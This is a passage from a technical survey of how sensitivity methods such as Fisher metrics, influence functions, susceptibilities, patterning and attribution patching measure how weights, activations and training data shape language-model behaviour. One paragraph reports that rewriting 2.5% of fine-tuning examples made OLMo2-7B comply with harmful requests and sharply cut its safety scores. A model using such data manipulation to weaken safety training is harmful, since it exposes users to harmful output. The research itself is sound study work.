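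The predicted KL of a particular change doesn't have this problem. Raising a from 1 to 1.01 in the original model has the same effect as raising it from 10 to 10.1 in the rewritten one, and the formula predicts about 0.00001 nats for both.

### The pullback metric

For activations, researchers can calculate the KL of a proposed change without building a matrix over all the weights. Let δh be a small change to an activation vector h somewhere in the middle of the model. The remaining layers turn it into a change of Jδh in the final vector, where J is the Jacobian of those layers. The output matrix W turns that into a change of WJδh in the logits. Putting this into the formula for logits gives

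KL ≈ ½ δhᵀ G δh, with G = JᵀHJ and H = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

G is called the pullback metric because it carries the Fisher information of the output back to an earlier layer. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses G to find the best direction for steering and describes H as the covariance of the rows of W. Each row belongs to one token, so H is large in directions that separate the tokens to which the model assigns substantial probability.

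The two-number Jacobian from the previous section shows what H adds:

J = [ 3 1 ; 1 3 ]

Suppose that the first number in the final vector is the logit of the token with probability 0.7, and that the second number doesn't affect the logits. Then

G = 0.21 × [ 9 3 ; 3 1 ]

Raising the first activation by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.03 and produces a KL divergence of about 0.00009 nats. Raising the first activation by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.03 moves the final vector by 0.08, more than twice as far as the first change does, but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The Jacobian alone would rank the second change higher.

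Real models have many directions that don't affect the output to this order of approximation. Cavanagh and colleagues applied the pullback metric to the embeddings of customer messages to a bank's chatbot. In Qwen3-0.6B, a nine-token message has 9,216 embedding numbers, but they influence the output through a final vector of 1,024 numbers, so at least 8,192 independent directions have no effect to this order. Sensitivity is also very uneven across directions in the final vector. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) analysed six models on natural text and found that the five most sensitive directions accounted for 55% of the total sensitivity.

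That percentage depends on the choice of coordinates, as the scores of weights do. Picozzi notes that an engineer can stretch or mix the activations at any layer without changing the model's behaviour, by adjusting the next layer to compensate. G changes with the coordinates, so the predicted KL of any given intervention stays the same. But the "most sensitive direction" is the one with the largest effect for its length, and stretching the activations changes their lengths, so a different direction can become the most sensitive.

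### How well the pullback metric predicts real changes

Picozzi compared the KL predicted by the pullback metric with the KL measured after a small change to the activations. The test covered 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, across 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with changes made a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model. Without any adjustment to fit the predictions to the measurements, the ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

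The formula is a mathematical result, so the ratio has to approach 1 as the change shrinks. The test shows that the calculation works in practice across several model designs, and that some changes are both large enough to measure and small enough for the formula to hold. Useful changes may be larger than that, and in other experiments, Picozzi found that predictions became less accurate as interventions grew.

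A second experiment tested changes that researchers make in practice. It used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation into a short list of active features. Picozzi switched off active features one at a time in Pythia-410M, 303 times in total, and measured the KL each time. The pullback predictions had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured values. Ranking the features by how strongly they were active gave 0.896, so most of the ordering could be predicted without any geometry. A rank correlation also does not show whether the predicted sizes were right, and all 57 features came from one layer of one small model.

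Multiplying the gradient by the change in activation predicted how far a feature would move a chosen set of tokens better than the pullback metric G did, with a rank correlation of 0.987. That method measures only the effect on those tokens, whereas G adds up the disturbance to all outcomes.

The effect of replacing a word is harder to predict. Cavanagh and colleagues made 50 single-token substitutions in each of 200 bank messages and measured how far each one moved the probabilities for the next token. For Qwen3-0.6B, the pullback metric at the original message had an average rank correlation of only 0.22 with the real effect, against 0.21 for the plain distance between embeddings. For GPT-2, the figures were 0.35 and 0.06. Adding up the metric at six points on a straight line between the original and edited messages raised its correlation to 0.90 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.94 for GPT-2. Running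 the model on the edited message gives the exact effect with less computation, so the six-point calculation is useful for explaining effects rather than predicting them.

### First order local Influence

Dai, Yang and colleagues present a different measure in *Breach in the Shield* (EACL 2026). It divides one sensitivity by another, which removes the dependence on coordinates. They call it First order local Influence (FI), which is not Fisher information. It scores weights, dimensions of a token's embedding and pixels in an image. *Perturbation selection and influence measures in local influence analysis* (2008) introduced the formula to measure how much a small perturbation affects a statistical model.

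The calculation starts with an outcome f, here the negative log probability of the answer the model currently prefers. For a weight or group of weights with gradient ∇f and Fisher information G,

FI = ∇fᵀ G⁻¹ ∇f

FI is the largest squared change in f per unit of squared distance that the output distribution moves. In the two-weight example, the slope of f with respect to a is −0.3b, so FI is 0.09b² / 0.21b², or about 0.43. Because b² cancels, a has the same score in the original and rewritten models.

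The drawback of this cancellation is that b also gets a score of 0.43, as would a weight with a thousandth of its effect. If a single weight's score stays the same under every rescaling, it can't depend on how strongly the weight affects the output. With only two possible answers, every weight that has any effect gets the same score. With more answers, the score depends on how the weight's effect is shared among them, but still not on the size of that effect.

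Even so, Dai and colleagues found large differences in practice. In models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, a small subset of weights and input dimensions with high FI accounted for a disproportionate share of the models' fragility. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, removing a small share of the highest-scoring weights severely damaged performance, while removing the same share at random from the other weights usually made little difference. One possible reason for the differences is that software that inverts G has to discard values very close to zero, so weights with negligible effects may score zero and drop out of the ranking.

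The contrast was less clear when the models wrote free text. At one removal rate, the largest model's answers overlapped with its original answers by 0.40 after targeted removal and 0.43 ± 0.06 after random removal. Random removal is also a weak comparison. Removing the weights with the largest values, or the highest ordinary Fisher scores, would have shown whether FI finds fragile weights that simpler measures miss. Dai and colleagues did compare FI with the size of the Jacobian on inputs. FI did better in four of five categories of image question, but on text it led by about one percentage point or less in the two larger models they tested.

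They also used the scores to protect weights when merging two models, one fine-tuned for mathematics and the other for medicine. Merging combines the two models' weights, which can damage the skills of both. Keeping each model's high-FI weights intact raised average accuracy from 52.4% to 53.3% for plain averaging and from 58.1% to 59.5% for a more elaborate method, but made almost no difference for a third method. Protecting too many weights made the merged model worse, because each protected weight comes from only one of the two models.

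## Influence functions and susceptibilities: sensitivity to training data

A training example affects the output only through the weights, so the direct way to measure its effect is to retrain the model without it and compare the two models. This method, called leave-one-out retraining, would take a million training runs to measure every example in a dataset of a million. Influence functions, which come from 1970s statistics, use the original model to estimate the result without retraining.

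### Deriving the influence formula

The derivation treats an example's presence in the data as a number that can vary smoothly. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise J, the average loss over n examples. Suppose one example z gets a little extra weight, ε:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε to −1/n removes z completely. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every ε

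∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The example pulls on the weights with a force equal to minus its gradient, and the weights move furthest where the loss is nearly flat. Now let f be any measure of behaviour, such as the loss on a test question. By the chain rule, the influence of z on f is

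df/dε = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Removing z changes f by about −1/n times this amount.

Suppose the model is a single number θ that predicts a restaurant's rating, with a loss of half the squared error. Ten ratings average 4, so training gives θ = 4. We want to estimate how much removing a rating of 6 would raise the loss on a new rating of 5. The gradients are 4 − 6 = −2 and 4 − 5 = −1, and H is 1, so the influence is −2 and the predicted rise is 0.2. The actual rise is 0.247. With 1,000 ratings that average 4, one rating is a much smaller share of the data, so the prediction is more accurate, and the predicted and actual rises both round to 0.00200.

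### Assumptions that neural networks break

The rating example has a single best answer, training reaches it, and H has an inverse. Neural networks usually lack all three properties. Many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, so a second training run can end at different weights by chance. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the gradient isn't zero. The loss is often flat in some directions, such as rescalings of weights that leave the model's behaviour unchanged. H then has no inverse, because inverting it would mean dividing by zero.

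The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of H, which also changes what the formula estimates. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), influence in a neural network approximates the "proximal Bregman response", which is how the existing model would respond to extra weight on z if penalties kept the model close to its current parameters and predictions. Influence doesn't directly predict the result of retraining from scratch.

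Leave-one-out retraining can miss the influence of documents that repeat the same information. If a hundred documents name the capital of Poland, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, though removing all of them might erase the fact. *IMU* (2025), a paper on unlearning, cites a study by Basu and colleagues which found that influence estimates for deep networks often fail to predict the results of retraining, and that their accuracy depends on the network's depth, width and regularisation.

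### Three approximations to the Hessian

Like the full Fisher matrix, H is far too large to compute for a language model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, compare three ways around this:

- GradSim ignores curvature and scores a training example by how closely its gradient matches the query's.
- TrackStar replaces H with the average product of compressed gradients, a form of empirical Fisher.
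- K-FAC replaces H with the true Fisher information, one layer at a time. It builds each layer's matrix from two much smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A refinement, EK-FAC, corrects the sizes of the resulting curvatures, at the cost of another pass through the data.

Sindlinger and colleagues also scale every gradient to the same length, so that a few examples with very large gradients don't dominate the ranking. The score therefore shows whether training on an example moves the model in the relevant direction, but not how far.

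### Do high scores find the examples a model learned from?

Earlier evaluations on large models did not check whether high-scoring examples had the property that mattered. Sindlinger and colleagues built a test with a known answer by removing the training sentences that contained a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction. They then trained one GPT-2-type model on the full corpus and another on the remaining sentences. If only the first model prefers "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", that preference probably came from the removed sentences.

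For each such case, they ranked a sample of about 5 million training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten came from the removed set. For comparison, they ran the same test with BM25, a keyword search that favours documents sharing rare words with the query.

They tested four grammatical properties and a set of facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland". For the facts, they removed every sentence that mentioned both names, and any sentence that mentioned only one of them if that name was not very common. The table shows the results for their largest models. Guessing would score 50% on the grammar questions and close to zero on the facts.

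| Property | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, filtered data | Removed sentences in top ten, best influence method | BM25 by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | Worse |
| "Which girls ran?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | Up to 51% | About equal |
| "Not playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | Up to 51% | Worse |
| "Hurt himself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% | Worse |
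| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% | Worse |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. Few of the 5 million sentences mention both Warsaw and Poland, so even 26% is far better than chance. But someone who used these rankings to find the source of a fact would mostly read sentences that don't mention both entities in it.

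The comparison with BM25 depends on how the test works. "Himself" and "herself" are single words, so a keyword search like BM25 finds them easily. On facts, subtracting the incorrect sentence cancels the words that the two sentences share, so BM25 has little more than the name of the answer to match. BM25's results improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone. Earlier studies that they cite found keyword search better than gradient methods at retrieving sentences that state a fact.

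Many of the other sentences in the top ten were related to the property. In "The boy hurt his knee", for example, the pronoun matches "boy" but isn't reflexive. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22%, overlapping with these groups. Scaling every gradient to the same length favours such fragments, because one name makes up most of a short text.

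A related sentence isn't necessarily a wrong answer, since it may have helped the model learn. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Sindlinger and colleagues tested this on 15 grammatical phenomena. They report that accuracy fell more when they removed the most influential sentences that did not contain the construction than when they removed the same number of sentences at random. Both studies used small models, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained with only one random seed at each model size.

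Different attribution methods also produce different rankings. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Rankings from two gradient methods agreed moderately, but rankings from a gradient method and a text-similarity method agreed little. An investigator looking for the documents that caused an answer may therefore get a different list from each kind of method.

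### Replaying the training run

Another family of methods avoids the assumption that training has reached a minimum by following the run step by step. Suppose training had left z out of the update at step t. The estimated effect on f at the final step T is

η_t ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1}) ∇L(z, θ_t)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The formula contains no inverse. Leaving out z displaces the weights by η_t∇L(z, θ_t). Each bracket carries that displacement through one later step, and ∇f converts the final displacement into a change in behaviour.

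Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared such estimates with real retraining that left one example out of one update. They identified three sources of error: a formula that doesn't match the training procedure, the first-order approximation, and numerical noise in the hardware. The biggest mismatch was the optimiser, because the formula above assumes plain gradient descent but most modern models are trained with AdamW. AdamW rescales each weight's step using running averages of past gradients, so leaving out one example also changes the size of later steps. They derived a version of the formula that accounts for this. The table shows rank correlations between estimated and true effects for some of their tests.

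| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image network | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The first row shows the largest relative improvement, 500%, but its corrected estimate is still nearly useless. The remaining error is mostly first-order. It grows with the learning rate and the number of training steps left, because each step adds a small error. This suggests that estimates are least reliable for examples the model saw early in a long run. When Deng and colleagues used the scores to select training data, looking only a few steps ahead often worked at least as well as looking to the end of training.

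These tests are also less demanding than ordinary leave-one-out retraining, because the retrained model was trained on the same data in the same order, with z left out at only one step.

### Reweighting and rewriting influential examples

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested whether influence scores predict what happens when developers alter many training examples at once to change a behaviour. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The target behaviour was abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention, and selected the top 2.5% ("helpful") and the bottom 2.5% ("harmful").

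According to the formula, deleting the harmful examples or doubling the weight of the helpful ones should make a model abstain more. In practice the effects were weak and unstable, and some were in the opposite direction. Other weights also showed no consistent relation between the size of the change and the size of the effect.

Luo and colleagues then kept the selected instructions but replaced their answers. When they changed the answers of harmful examples to abstentions, OLMo2-7B abstained on 63.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 46.9%, compared with 50.2% when they did the same to random examples. The share of its abstentions that were justified fell from 77.0% to 67.7%, so part of the gain came from a greater overall tendency to abstain. Replacing the answers with attempted replies lowered abstention in all four models.

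A likely reason for the difference is that deleting an example only removes the effect of its original answer on the model, and other examples in the dataset may have the same effect. Giving the example a new answer trains the model towards a different response. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the influence of the harmful examples with abstentions as their answers, the scores changed sign. The ranking therefore identified instructions relevant to the behaviour, even though it failed to predict the effect of reweighting them.

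Choosing which examples to rewrite mattered less consistently for safety. Luo and colleagues rewrote 2.5% of the examples to make OLMo2-7B comply with harmful requests. On one benchmark, its safety score fell from 0.792 to 0.334 when they rewrote the helpful examples and to 0.346 when they rewrote random ones, so the ranking made almost no difference. On HarmBench, another test of harmful requests, the score fell from 0.841 to 0.416 with helpful examples and to 0.631 with random ones.

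### Replacing the loss with a concept

One weakness of the standard method is that its f, the loss on a test answer, depends on the answer's vocabulary, grammar and subject as well as the behaviour of interest. If the answer is dangerous medical advice, the most influential training examples may simply be about medicine.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) instead uses an f that measures how strongly the model's activations point along a direction that represents a concept. The direction can come from a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) or a sparse autoencoder feature. The rest of the formula stays the same.

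Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly, and on real fine-tuning data. It performed about as well as ordinary influence functions. They also show that some simple methods, such as ranking examples by how strongly they activate a probe, are first-order approximations of Concept Influence. The main practical gain is the speed of these approximations, which ran more than 20 times faster than gradient methods and remained competitive when the training data closely resembled the evaluation data.

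An example that strongly matches a concept isn't always useful to change. Luo and colleagues also used a probe for unanswerable questions to select examples. Rewriting these weakened abstention about as well as rewriting influential examples did, but strengthened it much less, probably because many of the probe-selected examples already taught the model to abstain.

### Susceptibilities

Influence functions describe a single trained model. Susceptibilities describe an average over many nearby settings of the weights, each weighted by how well it fits the data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, give a setting w a probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w)), where L is its loss and β controls how strongly the average favours low losses. A further penalty keeps w close to the trained model. Let ⟨φ⟩ be the average of some quantity φ, such as the loss on a test set. If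 a fraction h of the training data switches to a new source, the susceptibility of φ is

χ = (1/nβ) d⟨φ⟩/dh, at h = 0

This derivative equals a covariance:

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where ΔL is a setting's loss on the new data minus its loss on the old. To see why, suppose that two settings fit the original data equally well, so each has a probability of 50%. After "The food was", one gives "excellent" 40% and the other gives it 80%, for an average of 60%. The new source contains favourable reviews, and ΔL is 1 for the first setting and 0 for the second. With nβ = 1, moving a tenth of the data to the new source multiplies the first setting's weight by exp(−0.1), or 0.905. The probabilities become 47.5% and 52.5%, and the average rises to 61.0%.

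The covariance formula gives the same answer without recalculating the probabilities. The covariance of φ and ΔL is −0.1, so χ is 0.1, and a shift of 0.1 should raise the average by 0.01. Settings that fit the new data well gain weight, so the average moves towards their values of φ. If φ didn't vary with ΔL, the average wouldn't move.

Researchers can therefore estimate the response to any new data from a sample of settings near the existing model. They collect the sample by running gradient descent with added random noise, recording φ and the loss on each training example as it runs. This doesn't require inverting the Hessian, so a flat direction in the loss doesn't cause division by zero, and the sampler just moves along it. Where the loss is shaped like a bowl, the sampled settings spread out in proportion to H⁻¹, and the covariance between φ and the training losses reduces to the influence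 formula.

Baker and colleagues applied this to a language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. For each head, φ was the loss when only that head's weights varied. The responses separated heads that predict common word sequences from the induction circuit, a group of heads that detect a repeated phrase and copy what followed it last time.

### Patterning

A table of susceptibilities, with a row for each measured quantity and a column for each training example, predicts how a change in the data, dh, would change those quantities: dμ = χ dh. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run this backwards. They choose the change they want and calculate the data that should produce it:

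dh = χ⁺ dμ

χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that achieves the target, to first order.

They first tried to control the induction circuit in Baker and colleagues' model. The calculation mostly picked out tokens in repeated phrases. Giving these tokens zero weight in training almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Giving them four times the usual weight made the heads form sooner, and often produced three of them instead of one or two. A researcher who knew what the circuit does could have guessed this, so the result shows only that the method can recover an expected answer.

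A more difficult test involved networks that classify strings of brackets. The training data fitted two rules equally well. One accepts a string if its brackets nest correctly, and the other accepts it if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find examples that would make one rule "harder" than the other, so that fewer nearby weight settings would implement it well. They then trained 100 networks on each version of the data and tested them on strings such as "))((", which only the counting rule accepts. A score of 1 means that a network follows the nesting rule.

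On the original data, the average score was 0.310. Adding strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets lowered it to 0.004, and all 100 networks learned to count. Adding strings with almost equal numbers of brackets raised it to 0.497, as intended. These strings raised the score by making both rules easier, the nesting rule more than the counting rule, although the prediction was that they would make the counting rule harder.

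*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train a chatbot to give better ones. Reward models tend to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers. Wang and colleagues started from Gemma 2 9B and 74,508 pairs of answers, with the better answer in each pair labeled. They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a test with three levels. The better answer is longer or more formatted at the Easy level, matches the worse one in style at the Normal level, and is shorter or less formatted at the Hard level.

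Wang and colleagues aimed for a higher loss at the Easy level and lower losses at the other two. The calculation gave every training pair a new weight, and about 5% of the weights were negative. For those pairs, they swapped the labels, so that the model learned to prefer the other answer. In a second version, they set 15 targets, one for each of five kinds of question at each of the three levels. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate test of reward models.

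| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, 3 targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, 15 targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three targets, the reward model became less biased but no more accurate overall, because accuracy rose 14.2 points at the Hard level and fell 14.0 points at the Easy level. On chat questions, Easy and Hard accuracy were almost equal afterward, at 65.5% and 65.9%, but on code, Hard accuracy barely changed, from 29.1% to 29.4%. RM-Bench supplied both the targets and the scores, and Wang and colleagues consulted RewardBench 2 when they chose their settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test.

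The worst side effect was that Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on harmless requests that sound dangerous, which a model should answer. Since each weight belongs to a particular training pair, Wang and colleagues could look for the cause. They found 2,112 pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred answer was at least twice as long. The calculation had given these pairs an average weight of only 0.27, partly because it penalised length. When they reset these weights to 1 and retrained, Easy accuracy fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, and the gain at the Hard level was unaffected.

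Patterning may have succeeded at reweighting where Luo and colleagues failed because it changes the weight of nearly every pair at once, whereas they changed only 2.5% of their examples. Label swaps may also account for part of the gain, since swapping labels is closer to rewriting an example than to reweighting it. In the version with 15 targets, 18% of the pairs had their labels swapped.

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, and each target then required a full retraining run. A rival method, SteerRM, needs no training because it switches off formatting features while the reward model runs. In its best results on other reward models, it raised Hard accuracy by 10.3 to 13.2 points. Patterning's extra computation is easier to justify if developers can reuse the data weights for other models. With three targets, the data weights from the 9B model raised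 Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points in Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B.

The theory applies to small changes in the data, but these changes were large. At the strength Wang and colleagues used, the formula predicts shifts in the losses about as big as the losses themselves. They treat the calculation as a guide to the direction of the change, and chose the strength by trial and error.

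## When a local estimate misjudges a real change

Jacobians, Fisher scores, influence estimates and the susceptibilities behind patterning all describe the effects of small changes. Even an exact derivative can give a poor forecast when the real change is large or happens together with other changes.

### Large steps

Suppose that one token has a probability of 1% and that another, after a different prompt, has a probability of 99%. The Fisher information for a single logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 in both cases, so the predicted KL divergence is the same for both. The exact KL divergence, when the logit rises by δ, is

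KL = ln(1 − p + p e^δ) − pδ

| Rise in logit | Predicted KL, both tokens | True KL, 1% token | True KL, 99% token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000050 | 0.000051 | 0.000048 |
| 1 | 0.0050 | 0.0070 | 0.0037 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.04 |

For a rise of 0.1, the prediction is within 4% of both true figures. For a rise of 5, it is about seven times too low for the first token, whose probability climbs from 1% to 60%, and three times too high for the second, whose probability rises only from 99% to 99.99%. These errors arise because Fisher information measures the curvature at the starting point, and the curvature changes as the probabilities change. For the first token, the curvature rises to 0.25 as the probability passes 50%, and for the second it falls towards zero.

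An auditor might care a lot about the first token if it begins a harmful answer. Its score is low because the model rarely produces it, but a strong intervention could make it the most likely token.

Picozzi avoided this error by testing the pullback metric with small changes. Deng and colleagues found that the same error caused most of the remaining error in their training-data estimates. One remedy is to recompute the derivative at several points between the start and end of the change, as Cavanagh and colleagues did for edited prompts. Another is to make the change and measure the result.

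### Neurons that matter only together

Changing one component at a time can mislead even when the measurement is exact. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, studied 21 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found a set of 3 to 45 neurons whose joint removal destroyed the model's ability to produce language. The set in Llama-3.2-1B has four neurons, and the table shows that model's perplexity on Wikipedia text with some or all of them set to zero.

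| Neurons set to zero | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | 1.6 million |

Removing any one of the four neurons adds 0.01 to 0.03 nats to the model's loss. If the neurons acted independently, removing all four would add about 0.09 nats, but it adds 11.4. Ranking neurons by gradient also failed to identify such a damaging group. In three models with about 70 billion parameters, removing up to 1,000 of the neurons with the largest gradients raised perplexity only modestly.

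Scoring neurons separately can still lead to such a set. Qin and colleagues added noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and removed the top one, then the top two, and so on until perplexity had risen tenfold. The ranking put the right neurons near the top, but only removing them together showed their combined effect. This search tests only sets from the top of one ranking, so it could miss others.

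### Global sensitivity analysis

Engineers have a standard approach to interactions, called global sensitivity analysis. Instead of changing one input from a fixed starting point, they vary all the inputs across a chosen range and work out how much of the output's variance each one accounts for. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, describe two such measures for independent inputs, both named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol:

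First-order index: Sᵢ = Var(E[f | Xᵢ]) / Var(f)

Total index: Tᵢ = E[Var(f | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(f)

The first-order index is the share of the variance that comes from input i alone. The total index adds every interaction that involves it.

If a plane can fly on any one of its four engines, switching off one engine at a time would suggest that none of them matters. We can instead toss a coin for each engine to decide whether it runs, and set f to 1 if the plane flies and 0 if it doesn't. The plane always flies when engine 1 runs and flies 7/8 of the time when engine 1 is off, so engine 1 has a first-order index of 1/15, or 7%. Engine 1 makes a difference only when the other three are off, which happens 1/8 of the time, so its total index is 8/15, or 53%. The four first-order indices add up to only 27%, so interactions account for the other 73% of the variance.

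Calculating both indices the standard way takes N(d + 2) runs of the model, where d is the number of inputs and N is the sample size. With 1,000 attention heads as inputs and a sample size of 1,000, that is about a million runs.

Morris screening takes less computation. It starts from a random point, changes one input at a time by a fixed step, and divides each change in the output by the size of the step. It repeats this from R starting points, which takes R(d + 1) runs for d inputs, or about 10,000 for 1,000 heads and ten starting points. If an input's effect varies widely between starting points, the input either interacts with others or has a nonlinear effect, but the method can't distinguish between the two. It can also miss rare interactions. In the plane example, a screening with ten random starting points has a 26% chance of failing to detect that engine 1 matters.

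*Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (Portone, Debusschere and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that removes the dependence on d. The method sorts an existing sample of runs into bins by the value of each input and compares the variance within bins to the total variance. It can handle neural networks with more than 10,000 inputs, but it gives only first-order indices, because total indices need far more samples. It would therefore give each engine an index of 7% and miss most of the engines' importance.

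For language models, choosing the range may be a bigger obstacle than computing time. Switching off each neuron with a probability of 50% would break the model on almost every run, so we would learn little about the working model. At a probability of 1%, the four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B would all be off in only about one run in 100 million.

Gradients can help with global analysis if they are averages over the whole range. Let νᵢ be the average squared derivative with respect to input i. For independent inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, Kucherenko and Iooss give the bound

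Tᵢ ≤ νᵢ / (π² Var(f))

If νᵢ is close to zero, input i is unimportant, even counting its interactions with other inputs. With backpropagation, ruling out inputs this way takes little compute.

An unimportant input can have a large νᵢ. Suppose f = x₁ + 0.01 sin(200πx₂). The second term has steep slopes, so ν₂ is about 20, while ν₁ is 1. But the term's amplitude is small, so x₂ accounts for only 0.06% of the variance of f.

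The diagonal of the Fisher information matrix is also an average of squared gradients, but it averages over data and outputs at a single setting of the weights. The bound uses an average over the range in which the weights might vary, so a low Fisher score doesn't rule out a weight's importance in the same way. *DSP-Reg* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a more direct link: if the weights vary slightly and independently, each weight's contribution to the output variance is roughly proportional to its Fisher score times its variance. When a weight's typical variation is proportional to its size, this product becomes the Fisher score times the square of the weight, the version that corrects for rescaling. The derivation treats the model as linear, which removes all interactions.

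### Replacing ablation with a gradient

Researchers often use activation patching, a refinement of ablation, to find which component drives a behaviour. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a name. They then rerun the first prompt, replacing one component's activation with its value from the second, and measure the change in a chosen output, such as the gap between two logits. This gives the exact effect of the swap but takes one run per component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in a model with 70 billion parameters.

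Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If a is the component's activation on the first prompt, a′ its activation on the second and M the chosen output, then

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

Saturated attention causes some of the largest errors. An attention head uses softmax to divide its attention between tokens. If one of two tokens scores 10 higher than the other and the swap makes their scores equal, its share falls to 50%, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a fall to only 99.95%. The same problem affects tokens that receive almost no attention. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight α becomes large only after its score has changed by about ln(1/α), which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001.

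Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. They also found that opposite effects can nearly cancel. If a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, its true effect is 0.05. Overestimating the second number by 5% shrinks the estimate to 0.0025, and the component drops out of the ranking. They address this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

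Attribution patching can also overestimate effects. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared it with activation patching on the connections between components. The two methods' results correlated weakly (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were on average about twice the true effects.

More recent tests show that the error depends heavily on the task. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured it on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. They also tested a correction that adds the next term of the Taylor expansion, ½δᵀHδ, where δ = a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. The table shows some of the results. In the "names" task, the model works out which of two people receives something, and in the "facts"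 task it completes a factual statement.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

On the names task in Pythia-410M, the swap was so large that a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. Splitting the change into five steps fixed the overshoot. On facts, the correction barely helped. Integrated Gradients should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows, but with ten steps it still had an error of 64% on the last row. Either ten steps are far too few or something other than curvature along the path causes much of the error.

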